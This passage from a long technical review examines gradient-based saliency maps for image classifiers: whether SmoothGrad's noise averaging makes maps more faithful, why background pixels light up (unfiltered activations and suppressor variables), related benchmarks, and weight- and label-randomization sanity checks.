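where $a$ is a noisy copy of the image. A pixel gets a large positive value if the score tends to be higher in copies where the noise happened to brighten it. In the first example, the response to the background is flat up to 0.2 and steep above it, and the best straight line through the noisy scores has a slope of 1.59.

The theorem doesn't cover LIME as most people run it, because C-LIME leaves out the distance weights, the penalty on complex models and the step that sorts input values into bins. Using gradients also takes much less computation for images. A least-squares fit with 150,528 unknown weights needs at least that many copies, while the number needed for SmoothGrad's guarantee grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

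### How large is the explanation gap?

The fluctuation hypothesis treats graininess as a defect of the raw map. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that it is a property of the network, which really does respond to very fine detail. On their account, a method that removes the grain explains a smoother substitute for the network. They define the explanation gap as the squared distance between the two gradients, added up over the data:

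$$\mathcal{G} = \int \big\lVert \nabla S_c(x) - \nabla \tilde S_c(x) \big\rVert^2 \, dx.$$

For the raw map the gap is zero by definition. In the two examples above, a single image contributes about 2.5 and 0.64.

Many explanation methods don't explicitly define the substitute network, so the researchers measure the gap indirectly. They break each map into waves of different frequencies and compute the expected frequency, which is the average frequency weighted by each wave's share of the map's power. Speckled maps have a higher expected frequency than maps of broad patches. The researchers use the difference in expected frequency between the raw and smoothed maps as a proxy for the gap.

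SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency from 0.390 to 0.286 in a small ReLU network trained on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. In ResNet-50, the expected frequency fell only from 0.263 to 0.247, and in the transformer ViT-B/16 from 0.222 to 0.221. These figures are averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000.

Smoothing can noticeably change where the highlights fall in a transformer's map even when the graininess does not change noticeably. Expected frequency doesn't depend on the location of the highlights. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it makes the measure unsuitable for comparing object and background. If every highlight moved from the dog to the wall behind it, the expected frequency could stay the same. In the 2026 measurements by Nishankar and colleagues, smoothing increased the object's share of a ViT-B/16 map from 30 to 40 percent.

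The gap counts every departure from the raw gradient as a loss, so it can't distinguish a meaningless fluctuation from a response the network needs.

The researchers have stronger evidence that the network causes the grain. They trained networks that were identical except for how sharply their units switched on, with ten random starts for each of four combinations of data and image size. Networks with sharper switching had raw maps with a higher expected frequency. The grain therefore depends on the network's design, although this doesn't establish that the network needs the fine detail to classify correctly.

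### Does the average predict larger changes better?

Supporters of smoothing can reply that a slope at a single point is a poor summary of a network's behaviour. Someone looking at a map usually wants to know what would happen if a region changed visibly, and an average over a neighbourhood may be a better guide to that. The first example makes it possible to check:

| Change in background brightness | True change in score | Prediction from raw slope (0) | Prediction from smoothed slope (1.59) |
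|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05 | 0 | 0 | +0.08 |
| +0.20 | 0 | 0 | +0.32 |
| +0.50 | +3.00 | 0 | +0.79 |
| +1.00 | +8.00 | 0 | +1.59 |

The raw slope is exact for changes up to +0.20, and the smoothed slope is closer from about +0.22. For random changes with a standard deviation of 0.2, smoothing reduces the mean squared error from 0.30 to 0.20. The smoothed slope is the least-squares fit for this noise, so no other single slope has a lower error, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the effect of turning the background white.

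Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, ran this kind of test on real networks. Their measure, infidelity, uses a map to predict how much the score will fall after a substantial change to the image:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top} M - (S_c(x) - S_c(x - I))\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $M$ is the map and $I$ is the change, which the experimenter subtracts from the image. The prediction is the sum of each pixel's change times its map value. The measure is the mean squared error of these predictions, so lower is better.

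| Images and type of change | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, change to a noisy reference image | 4.12 | 1.84 | 55% |
| Handwritten digits, removal of squares | 2.38 | 1.89 | 21% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), removal of squares | 15.99 | 13.94 | 13% |
| ImageNet photographs, removal of squares | 0.25 | 0.24 | 4% |

Smoothing reduced the error in every row, which is evidence against the view that it always makes a map less faithful. But the reduction was small for ImageNet photographs, the kind of image people most often use SmoothGrad on. A map that Yeh and colleagues optimised directly for the removal of squares had an error of 0.04 on these photographs, so both gradient maps were far from the best possible. In the last three rows, the researchers also multiplied the gradients by the difference between the image and a reference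 image, so those figures do not describe plain gradient maps.

According to the theory, smoothing should help only when the gradient varies much more between neighbouring images than the score's response to the change does, and when the prediction errors at neighbouring images point in different directions so that they cancel. This is a testable version of the fluctuation hypothesis. The experiments suggest that it describes small networks for handwritten digits fairly well and large networks for photographs much less well.

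Tan and Tian (2023) prove in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* that a SmoothGrad map can become less faithful as it becomes more robust, meaning less sensitive to small changes in the image. This is compatible with the earlier result, because Yeh and colleagues claim an improvement only for modest smoothing, and Tan and Tian don't claim that faithfulness always suffers.

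The average is also only loosely local. In an image with 150,528 values, nearly all noisy copies lie at about the same distance from the original, because the random differences even out over so many values. With 10 percent noise, that distance is about the same as if every value had risen by 0.1. The average therefore includes almost no images closer to the original than this. It also covers only independent changes to each value, which look like static. Replacing grass with sand changes thousands of neighbouring pixels together, so the average may be a poor guide to the network's response.

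### Stable maps can still be uninformative

Researchers often recommend smoothing because it makes maps stable, so that nearly identical images get nearly identical maps. Agarwal and colleagues proved that if the image moves by a small distance, its SmoothGrad map moves by at most that distance times $G/(2\sigma)$, where $G$ is the largest size the gradient can have and $\sigma$ is the noise level. Doubling the noise level halves this limit. The limit holds whether the noise averages away meaningless specks or the only response to the object.

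Stability makes maps harder to tamper with. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered photographs imperceptibly so that the maps showed whatever they wanted while the network's output barely changed. They found SmoothGrad maps much harder to manipulate than raw ones. But stability alone doesn't show that a map is faithful to the network, since, as Yeh and colleagues point out, the most stable map is one that stays the same for every image.

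Certified maps illustrate the difference. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) build them from any explanation method in four steps.

1. Make 100 noisy copies of the image, with noise of standard deviation 0.15, and compute a map for each.
2. In each map, mark a fixed share of the pixels, for example the top 30 percent, as important and the rest as unimportant.
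3. For each pixel, test statistically whether it gets the same mark in more than 75 percent of noisy copies.
4. Keep the mark if it passes, and otherwise leave the pixel undecided.

Every mark that remains is guaranteed, with a 0.1 percent risk of error, to stay the same for any change to the image up to a total distance of 0.10. A change of that size is tiny when spread evenly over the whole image. Each of the 150,528 values, which range from 0 to 1, moves by 0.00026, about a fifteenth of one step on the usual scale of 255. If only one value changes, it can move by 25 steps.

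The researchers tested 12 explanation methods, including the raw gradient but not SmoothGrad, on five ImageNet networks. They also arranged four photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid and checked whether the pixels certified as important for one class lay in that class's photograph.

Raw gradients with respect to the pixels produced maps with almost no certified pixels, but the few certified as important were in the right photograph more often than those of most other methods. Anani and colleagues also took gradients at the network's last spatial layer. These maps were among the most certifiable, but their certified pixels fell in the right photograph no more often than expected by chance. In ResNet-18 the maps were almost constant grid patterns, so a guarantee that they will not change is correct but does not help the viewer identify which photograph mattered.

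### Smoothing the network instead of the map

Another approach is to make the network itself smoother, so that its raw gradients are easier to read. The mildest version changes the network only while drawing the map. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced each ReLU in a trained network with softplus, a rounded version of it:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big).$$

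A smaller $\beta$ makes the bend rounder. For a network with a single ReLU layer, the resulting gradient provably equals SmoothGrad with infinitely many noisy copies and a noise distribution very close to a Gaussian. In the first example above, the $\beta$ that corresponds to $\sigma = 0.2$ is about 8.7, and the background slope becomes 1.50, close to SmoothGrad's 1.59. For deeper networks the equality no longer holds, although the maps look similar. The method needs one backward pass instead of dozens. Like SmoothGrad, however, it produces the gradient of a substitute network and raises the slope of the inactive background pixel.

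Mehrpanah and colleagues also trained small networks with softplus from the start. With $\beta = 0.9$, the expected frequency of the raw maps on Imagenette was 0.202, compared with 0.390 for the ReLU version. Adding SmoothGrad lowered it only to 0.196. The raw map has an explanation gap of zero because it is the exact gradient of the network that makes the predictions. No softplus unit is ever completely off. A unit with an input of −1 still passes on 29 percent of the gradient, so a background pixel that lights up through it does affect the score.

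Adding noise to the training images can also make gradient maps cleaner. Smilkov and colleagues found this in 2017 for both a handwritten-digit classifier and Inception v3. Combining noisy training with SmoothGrad gave the most coherent maps.

The most recent version builds on adversarial training, in which the software repeatedly searches for the tiny change to an image that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the changed image. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) adds a block after an early layer to blur the network's feature maps. It compares ordinary networks, adversarially trained networks, and adversarially trained networks with the added block. Sparsity in this table is the Gini index, which is higher when a map concentrates on fewer pixels. Output instability measures how much the map changes relative to the change in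 the class scores, and lower is better.

| Images | Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| | Sparsity of raw map | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Output instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Imagenette | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| | Sparsity of raw map | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
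| | Output instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and more stable when noise was added to the image, and the blurring block made them more stable still. But the ordinary networks had the lowest output instability. Bhusal and colleagues present the blurring block as a remedy for the output instability that adversarial training adds. It removed most of that increase on Imagenette but almost none on CIFAR-10.

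On Imagenette, the ordinary network misclassified 3.7 percent of the images, while the network with both changes misclassified 33.4 percent. Anyone who deploys the smoother network for its cleaner gradient map therefore has to accept more errors. That raw map is an exact account of the smoother network's sensitivity, but it can't be used to explain the ordinary network's decisions, because the two networks have different weights and may rely on different parts of the picture.

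## Why can a background pixel light up when it says nothing about the class?

A gradient map can measure a network's sensitivity exactly and still highlight background that has no statistical connection with the class. This can happen because the network never filters the background out, so irrelevant pixels still affect the score, or because the network relies on the background to cancel noise in the object's own pixels. The fluctuation hypothesis covers neither case, because it attributes the highlights to gradients that change erratically between nearly identical images. Highlights from these two causes can be steady across such images, and averaging over noisy copies then does not remove them.

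### Background that the network never filters out

A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in the image. Its ReLU units pass on every positive response, whether it comes from a dog or the wall behind it. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) argue that this is why gradient maps have specks in the background. A background pixel can have a non-zero gradient only if an unbroken chain of active units connects it to the class score. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the researchers found a lot of background activity in every convolutional layer, although they had expected the layers to remove most of it.

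The gradient can also grow on its way back to the pixels. Kim and colleagues tracked it layer by layer through Inception v4, a larger network trained on ImageNet. In irrelevant regions, it could be fairly small in the upper layers, but it grew as the backward pass multiplied it by each layer's weights. If the ratio of the background's gradient to the object's grew by 20 percent at each layer, it would be about six times as large after ten layers.

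Smoothing removes little of this gradient. Suppose a background unit's input is above the point where the unit switches off by one standard deviation of the noise. The unit stays on in 84 percent of the noisy copies, so the smoothed map keeps 84 percent of the gradient that passes through it. Noise also switches on some units that are off in the clean image, which adds to the background's gradient, as in the earlier example with 20 percent noise.

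### Two experiments on CIFAR-10

Kim and colleagues then tested whether the background activity affects the network's decision. They took 100 correctly classified images, ten from each class, and marked the outline of the object in each. They then blocked the background activations inside the network a few at a time, in each of 50 random orders, and recorded the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other nine. The average margin stayed positive throughout, so they concluded that background activations are generally irrelevant to the classification.

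In the other experiment, they pasted the same patch of 10 by 10 random pixels into the upper left corner of every training image and trained a new network. The patch covers about a tenth of a CIFAR-10 image. Test accuracy fell only from 74.6 to 73.1 percent, so the network had evidently learned to classify images by the rest of the picture. The gradient on the patch was still not zero. The researchers measured it only on the inner 8 by 8 pixels, because filters centred on the patch's edge also cover part of the photograph.

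They also added up the absolute values on the patch for several explanation methods. The total was non-trivial for SmoothGrad and most of the others. It was close to zero only for the researchers' own method and for DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity for a reference image. On ImageNet photographs, SmoothGrad highlighted similar features in different images of the same class, but it also highlighted background.

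In a further test, Kim and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked pixels of all CIFAR-10 images with a constant and retrained the network. A good ranking should reduce accuracy more than a random one. The area under the accuracy curve was almost the same for SmoothGrad (0.5536) and random removal (0.5562). However, they had first set the weaker values in the competing maps to zero to match the sparseness of their own maps. Pixels tied at zero have no meaningful order, which may explain part of the poor result.

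### Does an unchanged prediction mean the background has no influence?

The blocking experiment shows that the object is usually enough for the correct answer, but the background can still have an influence. Suppose a dog contributes 5 to the score for "dog" and the grass around it contributes 2, while the best other class scores 3. Removing the grass halves the margin from 4 to 2, but the answer is still "dog". If a fence hides part of the dog and reduces the dog's contribution to 2, the network answers "dog" with the grass (4 against 3) and something else without it (2 against 3).

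Kim and colleagues tested only images that the network had classified correctly. Networks of this kind misclassified about a quarter of the test images, and the background may matter more in those. Blocking units also doesn't remove all of the background, because units just inside the dog's outline already take in some grass. With 3-by-3 filters, a unit in the first layer covers one pixel beyond its own position in every direction, and a unit in the third layer covers at least three.

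The patch is identical in every image, so it cannot be associated with any class, but the score can still be sensitive to it. The gradient on the patch is correct, because changing one of its pixels slightly would change the score at the rate the map gives. Suppose the score contains the term $3p$, where $p$ is a patch pixel with the value 0.5 in every training image. The term adds 1.5 to the score for each of these images. A network with a constant 1.5 in its place and no connection to the pixel would make the same predictions on the training images, so training does not favour either version. Filters are also shared across the image, so one that has learned to detect the edge of a wing also responds to edges in the patch, which adds to the sensitivity.

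Kim and colleagues' results are good evidence that the network did not need most of the highlighted background to classify those 100 images correctly. They say the results refute the idea that scattered highlights are faithful to the network, but the map can still faithfully show the network's sensitivity to those pixels.

The researchers' remedy, RectGrad, changes the backward pass so that the gradient passes through a unit only if the unit's activation multiplied by the incoming gradient exceeds a threshold, set at a chosen percentile in each layer. For photographs of cabbage butterflies, thresholds between the 80th and 90th percentiles kept both the butterfly and flowers or grass in the map. Above the 95th percentile, mainly the spots on the wings remained. The researchers used the 98th percentile for their comparisons. Whether the flowers appear therefore depends partly on the threshold,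 and a RectGrad map without flowers does not prove that the network ignores them.

### Background that cancels noise

A suppressor is an input that has no statistical relation to the class by itself but improves the prediction when the network combines it with other inputs. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a minimal example with two inputs:

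$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

Here $s$ is the signal that determines the class, and $d$ is a disturbance independent of it. A classifier that computes $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $s$ exactly, although $x_2$ contains only $d$.

The gain can be large. Suppose $s$ is 2 for one class and −2 for the other, and $d$ varies around zero with a standard deviation of 5. The best classifier is right about 66 percent of the time with only $x_1$, does no better than guessing with only $x_2$, and is always right with both.

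Now take an image with $s = 2$ and $d = 5$, so that $x_1 = 7$, $x_2 = 5$ and the output is 2. The gradient is (1, −1) for every pair of inputs, so SmoothGrad returns exactly (1, −1) at any noise level and with any number of noisy copies. A map of absolute values shows the two inputs as equally bright, and so does SmoothGrad-Squared, while VarGrad shows both as black.

How the output responds to a change depends on whether the change affects one input or both:

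| Change | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Set $x_2$ to 0 and leave $x_1$ alone | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Remove the disturbance, $d = 0$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Double the disturbance, $d = 10$ | 12 | 10 | 2 |

Setting $x_2$ alone to 0 moves the output from 2 to 7, as its weight of −1 implies. But the output does not change with the disturbance $d$, which always reaches both inputs. The classifier needs $x_2$ to cancel $d$. Haufe and colleagues point out that such cases make it unclear what it means for a model to base its decision on a feature.

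### Lighting in a photograph

Lighting is the standard example for photographs. Suppose a network has to tell white rabbits from grey ones in front of the same wall. White fur reflects 80 percent of the light, grey fur 40 percent and the wall 50 percent. In light of strength 1.0, a grey rabbit has a pixel brightness of 0.4, and so does a white rabbit in light half as strong. Because the fur is equally bright in both photographs, the network has to use the wall to tell them apart. The wall's brightness is 0.5 in the first and 0.25 in the second, which gives information about the light but none about the rabbit's colour.

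Light multiplies brightness instead of adding to it, so the network has to use the ratio of fur brightness to wall brightness. It could do this with the score $\log(\text{fur}) - \log(\text{wall})$, which turns the ratio into a difference like $x_1 - x_2$. For the white rabbit in dim light, the gradients are 1/0.4 = 2.5 for the fur and −1/0.25 = −4 for the wall. Smoothing with 5 percent noise gives about 2.5 and −4.2. The wall's gradient is larger in magnitude, so the wall is brighter than the fur on the map.

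A real wall covers thousands of pixels. If the network averages 10,000 of them, each gets a ten-thousandth of the gradient, and the wall shows up as a faint, even haze that can still make up a large share of the map's total. The negative sign doesn't identify a suppressor either. If the disturbance lowered $x_1$ instead of raising it, giving $x_1 = s - d$, both weights would be positive.

In *EXACT*, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) describe the same possibility, that a network uses background pixels to normalise an image's brightness. Haufe and colleagues give weather and irrelevant objects that partly cover the labelled object as further examples. These cases are plausible, but nobody has shown how much of the highlighted background in ordinary SmoothGrad maps comes from them. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues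 (2023) say that the size of the effect in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between applications.

### How much weight can a suppressor get?

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, answered this mathematically for a slightly more realistic problem. The first input is 1 or −1 depending on the class, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s_1$. The second is pure noise with standard deviation $s_2$. The two noises have a correlation of $c$, so the second input reveals part of the noise in the first without revealing all of it. For the best possible classifier, the ratio of the weights is

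$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

In one of their examples, $c = 0.8$, $s_1^2 = 0.8$ and $s_2^2 = 0.5$. The ratio is then −1.01, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than that of the only informative input. Using the suppressor raises the accuracy from 87 to 97 percent. The ratio grows in magnitude as $s_2$ shrinks. If the background varies only a little but is correlated with the noise on the object, the classifier has to amplify it to cancel that noise. The suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative input, so keeping only the brightest pixels of a map does not reliably remove suppressors.

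The researchers derived formulas for a range of explanation methods and found that the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP (which divides a prediction among the inputs) all give suppressors non-zero importance. They did not include SmoothGrad, but it gives the same values as the gradient here because the classifier is linear. The methods that correctly give suppressors zero importance all use the statistics of the data. One of them, the pattern method, measures how each input varies together with the classifier's output.

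Checking a map by removing inputs leads to the same problem. In the example above, dropping the informative input raises the classifier's mean squared error by 1.02 and dropping the suppressor raises it by 0.25, so a removal test would confirm that the suppressor matters.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Wilming, Budding and colleagues tested explanation methods on artificial images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class signal had blobs in the upper left and lower left corners. A disturbance unrelated to the class had blobs in the upper left and upper right, so it overlapped the signal in the upper left. A linear classifier could measure the disturbance in the upper right corner and subtract it from the upper left. Across 100 datasets of 1,000 images, many methods, including the plain gradient, marked the upper right corner, which contained no information about the class. Some marked it more strongly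 than the lower left corner, where the signal was undisturbed. In the maps of single images, the gradient still separated signal from background better than most other methods for neural networks, though not as well as two methods that use the training data.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended this approach to tasks that a linear classifier cannot solve. They generated 12 datasets, each with 40,000 grey images of 64 by 64 pixels. Every image contains one or two tetrominoes, the four-block shapes known from the game Tetris. There are four tasks:

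- A T-shape near the top left or an L-shape near the bottom right is added to the background.
- The same shapes multiply the background's values instead.
- A T or an L appears at a random position and in a random rotation.
- Both shapes appear in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether they match.

Each task comes with three types of background: independent noise in every pixel, the same kind of noise after strong blurring, and ImageNet photographs. The blurring creates suppressors. Suppose the background has the value 0.5 at one pixel and the shape adds 0.2, giving 0.7. In blurred noise, a neighbouring pixel just outside the shape is also about 0.5, so subtracting it leaves about 0.2, the shape's contribution. With independent noise, the neighbour's value would be unrelated to the background at the first pixel, so subtracting it wouldn't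 recover the 0.2.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe trained a linear classifier, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, and required a test accuracy of at least 80 percent. They then compared sixteen explanation methods, but not SmoothGrad, so XAI-TRIS has no direct result for it. The closest methods are the plain gradient and Gradient SHAP, which also averages gradients over random samples. For the linear classifier's class scores, SmoothGrad would produce the same map as the plain gradient.

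One measure is the share of a map's total that falls on the shape. In most cases the maps were worse on blurred noise than on independent noise, and the decline was clearest for shapes in random positions. No method was best throughout, and networks with similar accuracy could have very different maps. On two of the tasks with blurred backgrounds, nearly all methods did worse than a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector that does not use the network. Such a filter easily detects shapes with fairly sharp edges on a smooth background.

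The researchers attribute the decline to suppressors, but a difference in the strength of the shapes may also have contributed. They adjusted that strength separately for each background so that the networks could learn the task. When the shapes were in random positions, their weight in the mixture was 0.575 with independent noise and only 0.375 with blurred noise. A fainter shape might receive a smaller share of the map even without suppressors. For the task with two matching or opposite shapes, the weight was 0.1 on both backgrounds, so that comparison is cleaner.

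EXACT turns these datasets into a platform where developers can submit explanation methods and have them scored and ranked on a leaderboard. When the team wrote the paper, they had tested the prototype only on XAI-TRIS and planned to add the 8-by-8 images and a set of brain scans with artificial lesions. In those scans, the surrounding tissue can help a network subtract the normal tissue underneath a lesion. Submitting SmoothGrad to EXACT would add the results missing from the comparison.

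### Highlights on something the network never saw in training

A suppressor gets its weight through training, because the network has to learn which pixels help cancel which noise. Clark and colleagues checked this in their 2026 watermark study. Besides the networks trained with watermarks mostly on dogs, they trained some with the watermark on half of the pictures of each class, and others with none. In the balanced set, the watermark carried no information about the class, but a network could benefit from detecting it and subtracting it from the animal underneath.

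In all three groups, watermarked areas received about twice the average importance, but only about the average when the same pictures had no watermark. The presence of a watermark explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in this measure, depending on the explanation method. Whether the watermark had been informative or balanced in training explained only 2 to 3 percent. Watermarks received the most importance in networks trained without them. These highlights can't come from learned suppression and fit better with Kim's account, in which filters respond to any sharp edge and the network never removes the response.

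The same study also varied the lightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. For four of the five explanation methods, the importance assigned to lightness depended mainly on how bright the test image was and hardly on whether lightness had been informative in training.

None of the five methods was SmoothGrad or the plain gradient, and some of the effect may be specific to the methods tested. When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour coding so that bright pixels had low values, three of the methods stopped giving watermarks extra importance and mostly gave them less than average. Those three depend strongly on the raw pixel values. A plain gradient map is not multiplied by those values. The other two methods still highlighted the watermarks after the reversal.

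### Removing suppressors from a map

Gjølbye and colleagues proposed a correction in 2025, called PatternLocal. It applies the pattern method to the neighbourhood of a single image.

1. Fit a linear model that imitates the network near the image. LIME does this, and a SmoothGrad map also consists of the weights of such a model.
2. Collect real training images and give more weight to those that resemble the image.
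3. Compute the linear model's output $\tilde y$ for each of them.
4. For every input $x_j$, measure how strongly it varies together with that output.

Without a further term that stabilises the estimate, the new value for each input is

$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, \tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y)}.$$

In the two-input example, $\tilde y = x_1 - x_2 = s$, and the correction turns the weights (1, −1) into (1, 0). The first input gets 1 because it contains $s$. The second gets 0 because it contains only $d$, which does not vary with $s$. The correction uses the linear model's output instead of the true class labels so that the result depends on the network, since the labels would be the same for every network.

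On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on the two-shape task. It also clearly beat them on shapes in random positions when the noise was independent. When the noise was blurred, it still beat the other explanation methods on those shapes, but simple edge detectors did as well or better. On brain scans with artificial lesions, the edge detectors failed in the examples shown, and PatternLocal's highlights matched the lesions better than LIME's. The comparison did not include SmoothGrad.

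Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings on separate images for which they knew the correct answer. This makes the comparison fair, but a user with ordinary photographs has no correct answers to tune with. PatternLocal also needs many similar training images in which the same position shows the same kind of thing. Brain scans meet this condition fairly well, but in holiday photographs the same pixel may show a wall in one picture and a rabbit in the next, so its covariance with the output has no clear meaning. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, which makes their correction least reliable for the kind of picture on which people most often use SmoothGrad.

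### Is weight on a suppressor an error?

For most purposes, Haufe and colleagues consider it an error to highlight a pixel that has no statistical association with the class. SmoothGrad can make this error, as the weights (1, −1) show. They argue that people assume such an association whenever they use a map to check a model or make a discovery. A radiologist who sees highlights on tissue unrelated to cancer may reject a model that works well. A scientist may search for the cause of a disease in a brain region that only helped the model cancel noise.

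A highlight suggests that the model's score depends on an input, but the model may be using that input to remove an unwanted effect from the score. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be exploiting the attribute, or it may be subtracting the attribute's effect from other inputs so that the final score does not depend on it. Similarly, when a map highlights a wall, the network may be using the wall to correct for the lighting.

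The weight on $x_2$ can be defended, because the classifier really does compute $x_1 - x_2$. A map of (1, 0) implies that setting $x_2$ to 0 changes nothing, but the output rises by 5. The weight on the suppressor also reveals a real weakness. Suppose a spotlight adds 3 to the wall and misses the rabbit. Then $x_1$ is still 7 but $x_2$ is 8, and the output falls from 2 to −1, which is the wrong class. Someone who had seen only the corrected map would have no reason to expect this failure.

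The critics accept part of this argument. Wilming, Budding and colleagues grant that finding the inputs that strongly influence a model may be useful for debugging. Haufe and colleagues say that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know every input the model uses. But the critics object that $x_1$ and $x_2$ move together in the data, so changing one alone creates an input that the model would not meet in normal use. The strength of this objection depends on where the network will run. In a laboratory with fixed lamps, the wall and the rabbit always share the same light, but outdoors a shadow can fall on only one of them.

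Taken literally, the statistical definition would make both shapes in the two-shape task of XAI-TRIS unimportant. Each shape is bright in half of the images of both classes, so a single pixel of a shape is not associated with the class, and only the two shapes together determine it. XAI-TRIS therefore also accepts features that are linked to the class by construction. But a suppressor such as the lamp is also unrelated to the class by itself and becomes informative once the other input is known. The two cases differ in how the data came about, since the class determines how the shapes combine but has no effect on the lamp. Researchers know this for artificial images because they wrote the program that generates them, but for photographs someone has to supply that knowledge from outside the map.

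Both sides agree that the weights are (1, −1). The SmoothGrad map correctly shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel, but it is wrong as a guide to which pixels are informative about the class. To find out how the network uses a highlighted wall, one can change the wall alone and then change the lighting of the whole scene. If the score changes in the first case but not in the second, the network is probably using the wall to correct for the light.

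## Does the map depend on what the network learned?

A gradient map depends on the photograph, the network's architecture and its trained weights, but only the weights hold what the network has learned. If a method drew much the same map for a network with random weights, a highlighted patch of grass would not be evidence of what the network had learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this problem. One replaces the trained weights with random ones, and the other trains a network on randomly shuffled labels.

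### Replacing the weights

The weight test destroys the network from the top down:

1. Compute the map of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Do the same for the next layer down, and continue until no trained weights remain.
4. At every stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

The researchers ran the test on Inception v3 in 17 stages, and on small networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. Their similarity measures included rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels from weakest to strongest, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. SSIM is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

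The plain gradient map and Grad-CAM changed when the weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation maps did not change at any stage of the randomization, even when every weight was random. For a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones, the Guided Backpropagation maps before and after randomization were virtually indistinguishable.

Integrated Gradients can pass or fail the randomization test depending on whether the software takes absolute values. After the researchers randomized several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird remained visible and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately.

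The study lists the plain gradient and Grad-CAM as passing, but discusses SmoothGrad's result only for the other test.

### Training on shuffled labels

For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it predicted the shuffled label for more than 95 percent of them. The network could do this only by memorising the images, and it did no better than guessing on new ones. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

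The plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps both changed substantially, so SmoothGrad's maps depend at least partly on what the network learned. Guided Backpropagation's maps changed too, but they still marked most of a digit as evidence for the class, so a viewer could easily have accepted them. However, the researchers ran this test only on images of digits and clothes with empty backgrounds, so it provides little evidence about highlights on grass or walls.

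### What an edge detector shows

An edge detector marks abrupt changes in brightness without using a network, yet its output looked very similar to some of the maps. Guided Backpropagation, the method that failed the weight test, produced the closest match. Because an edge detector would also outline a bird, a bird's outline in a map does not by itself show that the network recognised the bird, though a viewer may read it that way.

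Even untrained networks can produce such outlines. Adebayo and colleagues examined a network that slides a single random filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient for a pixel depends only on which nearby units are on. In a uniform area, they are usually all on or all off, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge, some are on and others off, so the gradient differs there.

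For example, suppose a row of six pixels crosses from a bright area to a dark one, and both areas continue beyond the row. The filter multiplies each pixel by 1, its left neighbour by −3 and its right neighbour by 3.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Plain gradient | 1 | 4 | 3 | −3 | −2 | 1 |
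| SmoothGrad, 10% noise | 1.0 | 3.8 | 2.9 | −2.0 | −1.4 | 0.7 |

Both maps highlight the edge, although the filter has learned nothing. A map could highlight a fence or a horizon behind an animal for the same reason. The researchers only suggest that a similar principle may apply to real networks, which have many layers.

### Why passing is not enough

If a method fails the weight test, that is a good reason to reject it for checking what a network has learned. Passing is much weaker evidence that the method works. For example, a gradient map flipped from left to right still changes whenever the weights do, so it passes both tests, but it highlights the wrong side of the picture.

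Researchers have nevertheless used a pass to justify their choice of method. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the test results as the reason for choosing the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* is more careful. Its gradient-based maps passed the weight test, but it does not claim that they locate lesions, because no veterinary specialist had assessed them.

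The size of the change is also a poor measure of quality. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that noisy maps have an advantage. SSIM contains the factor

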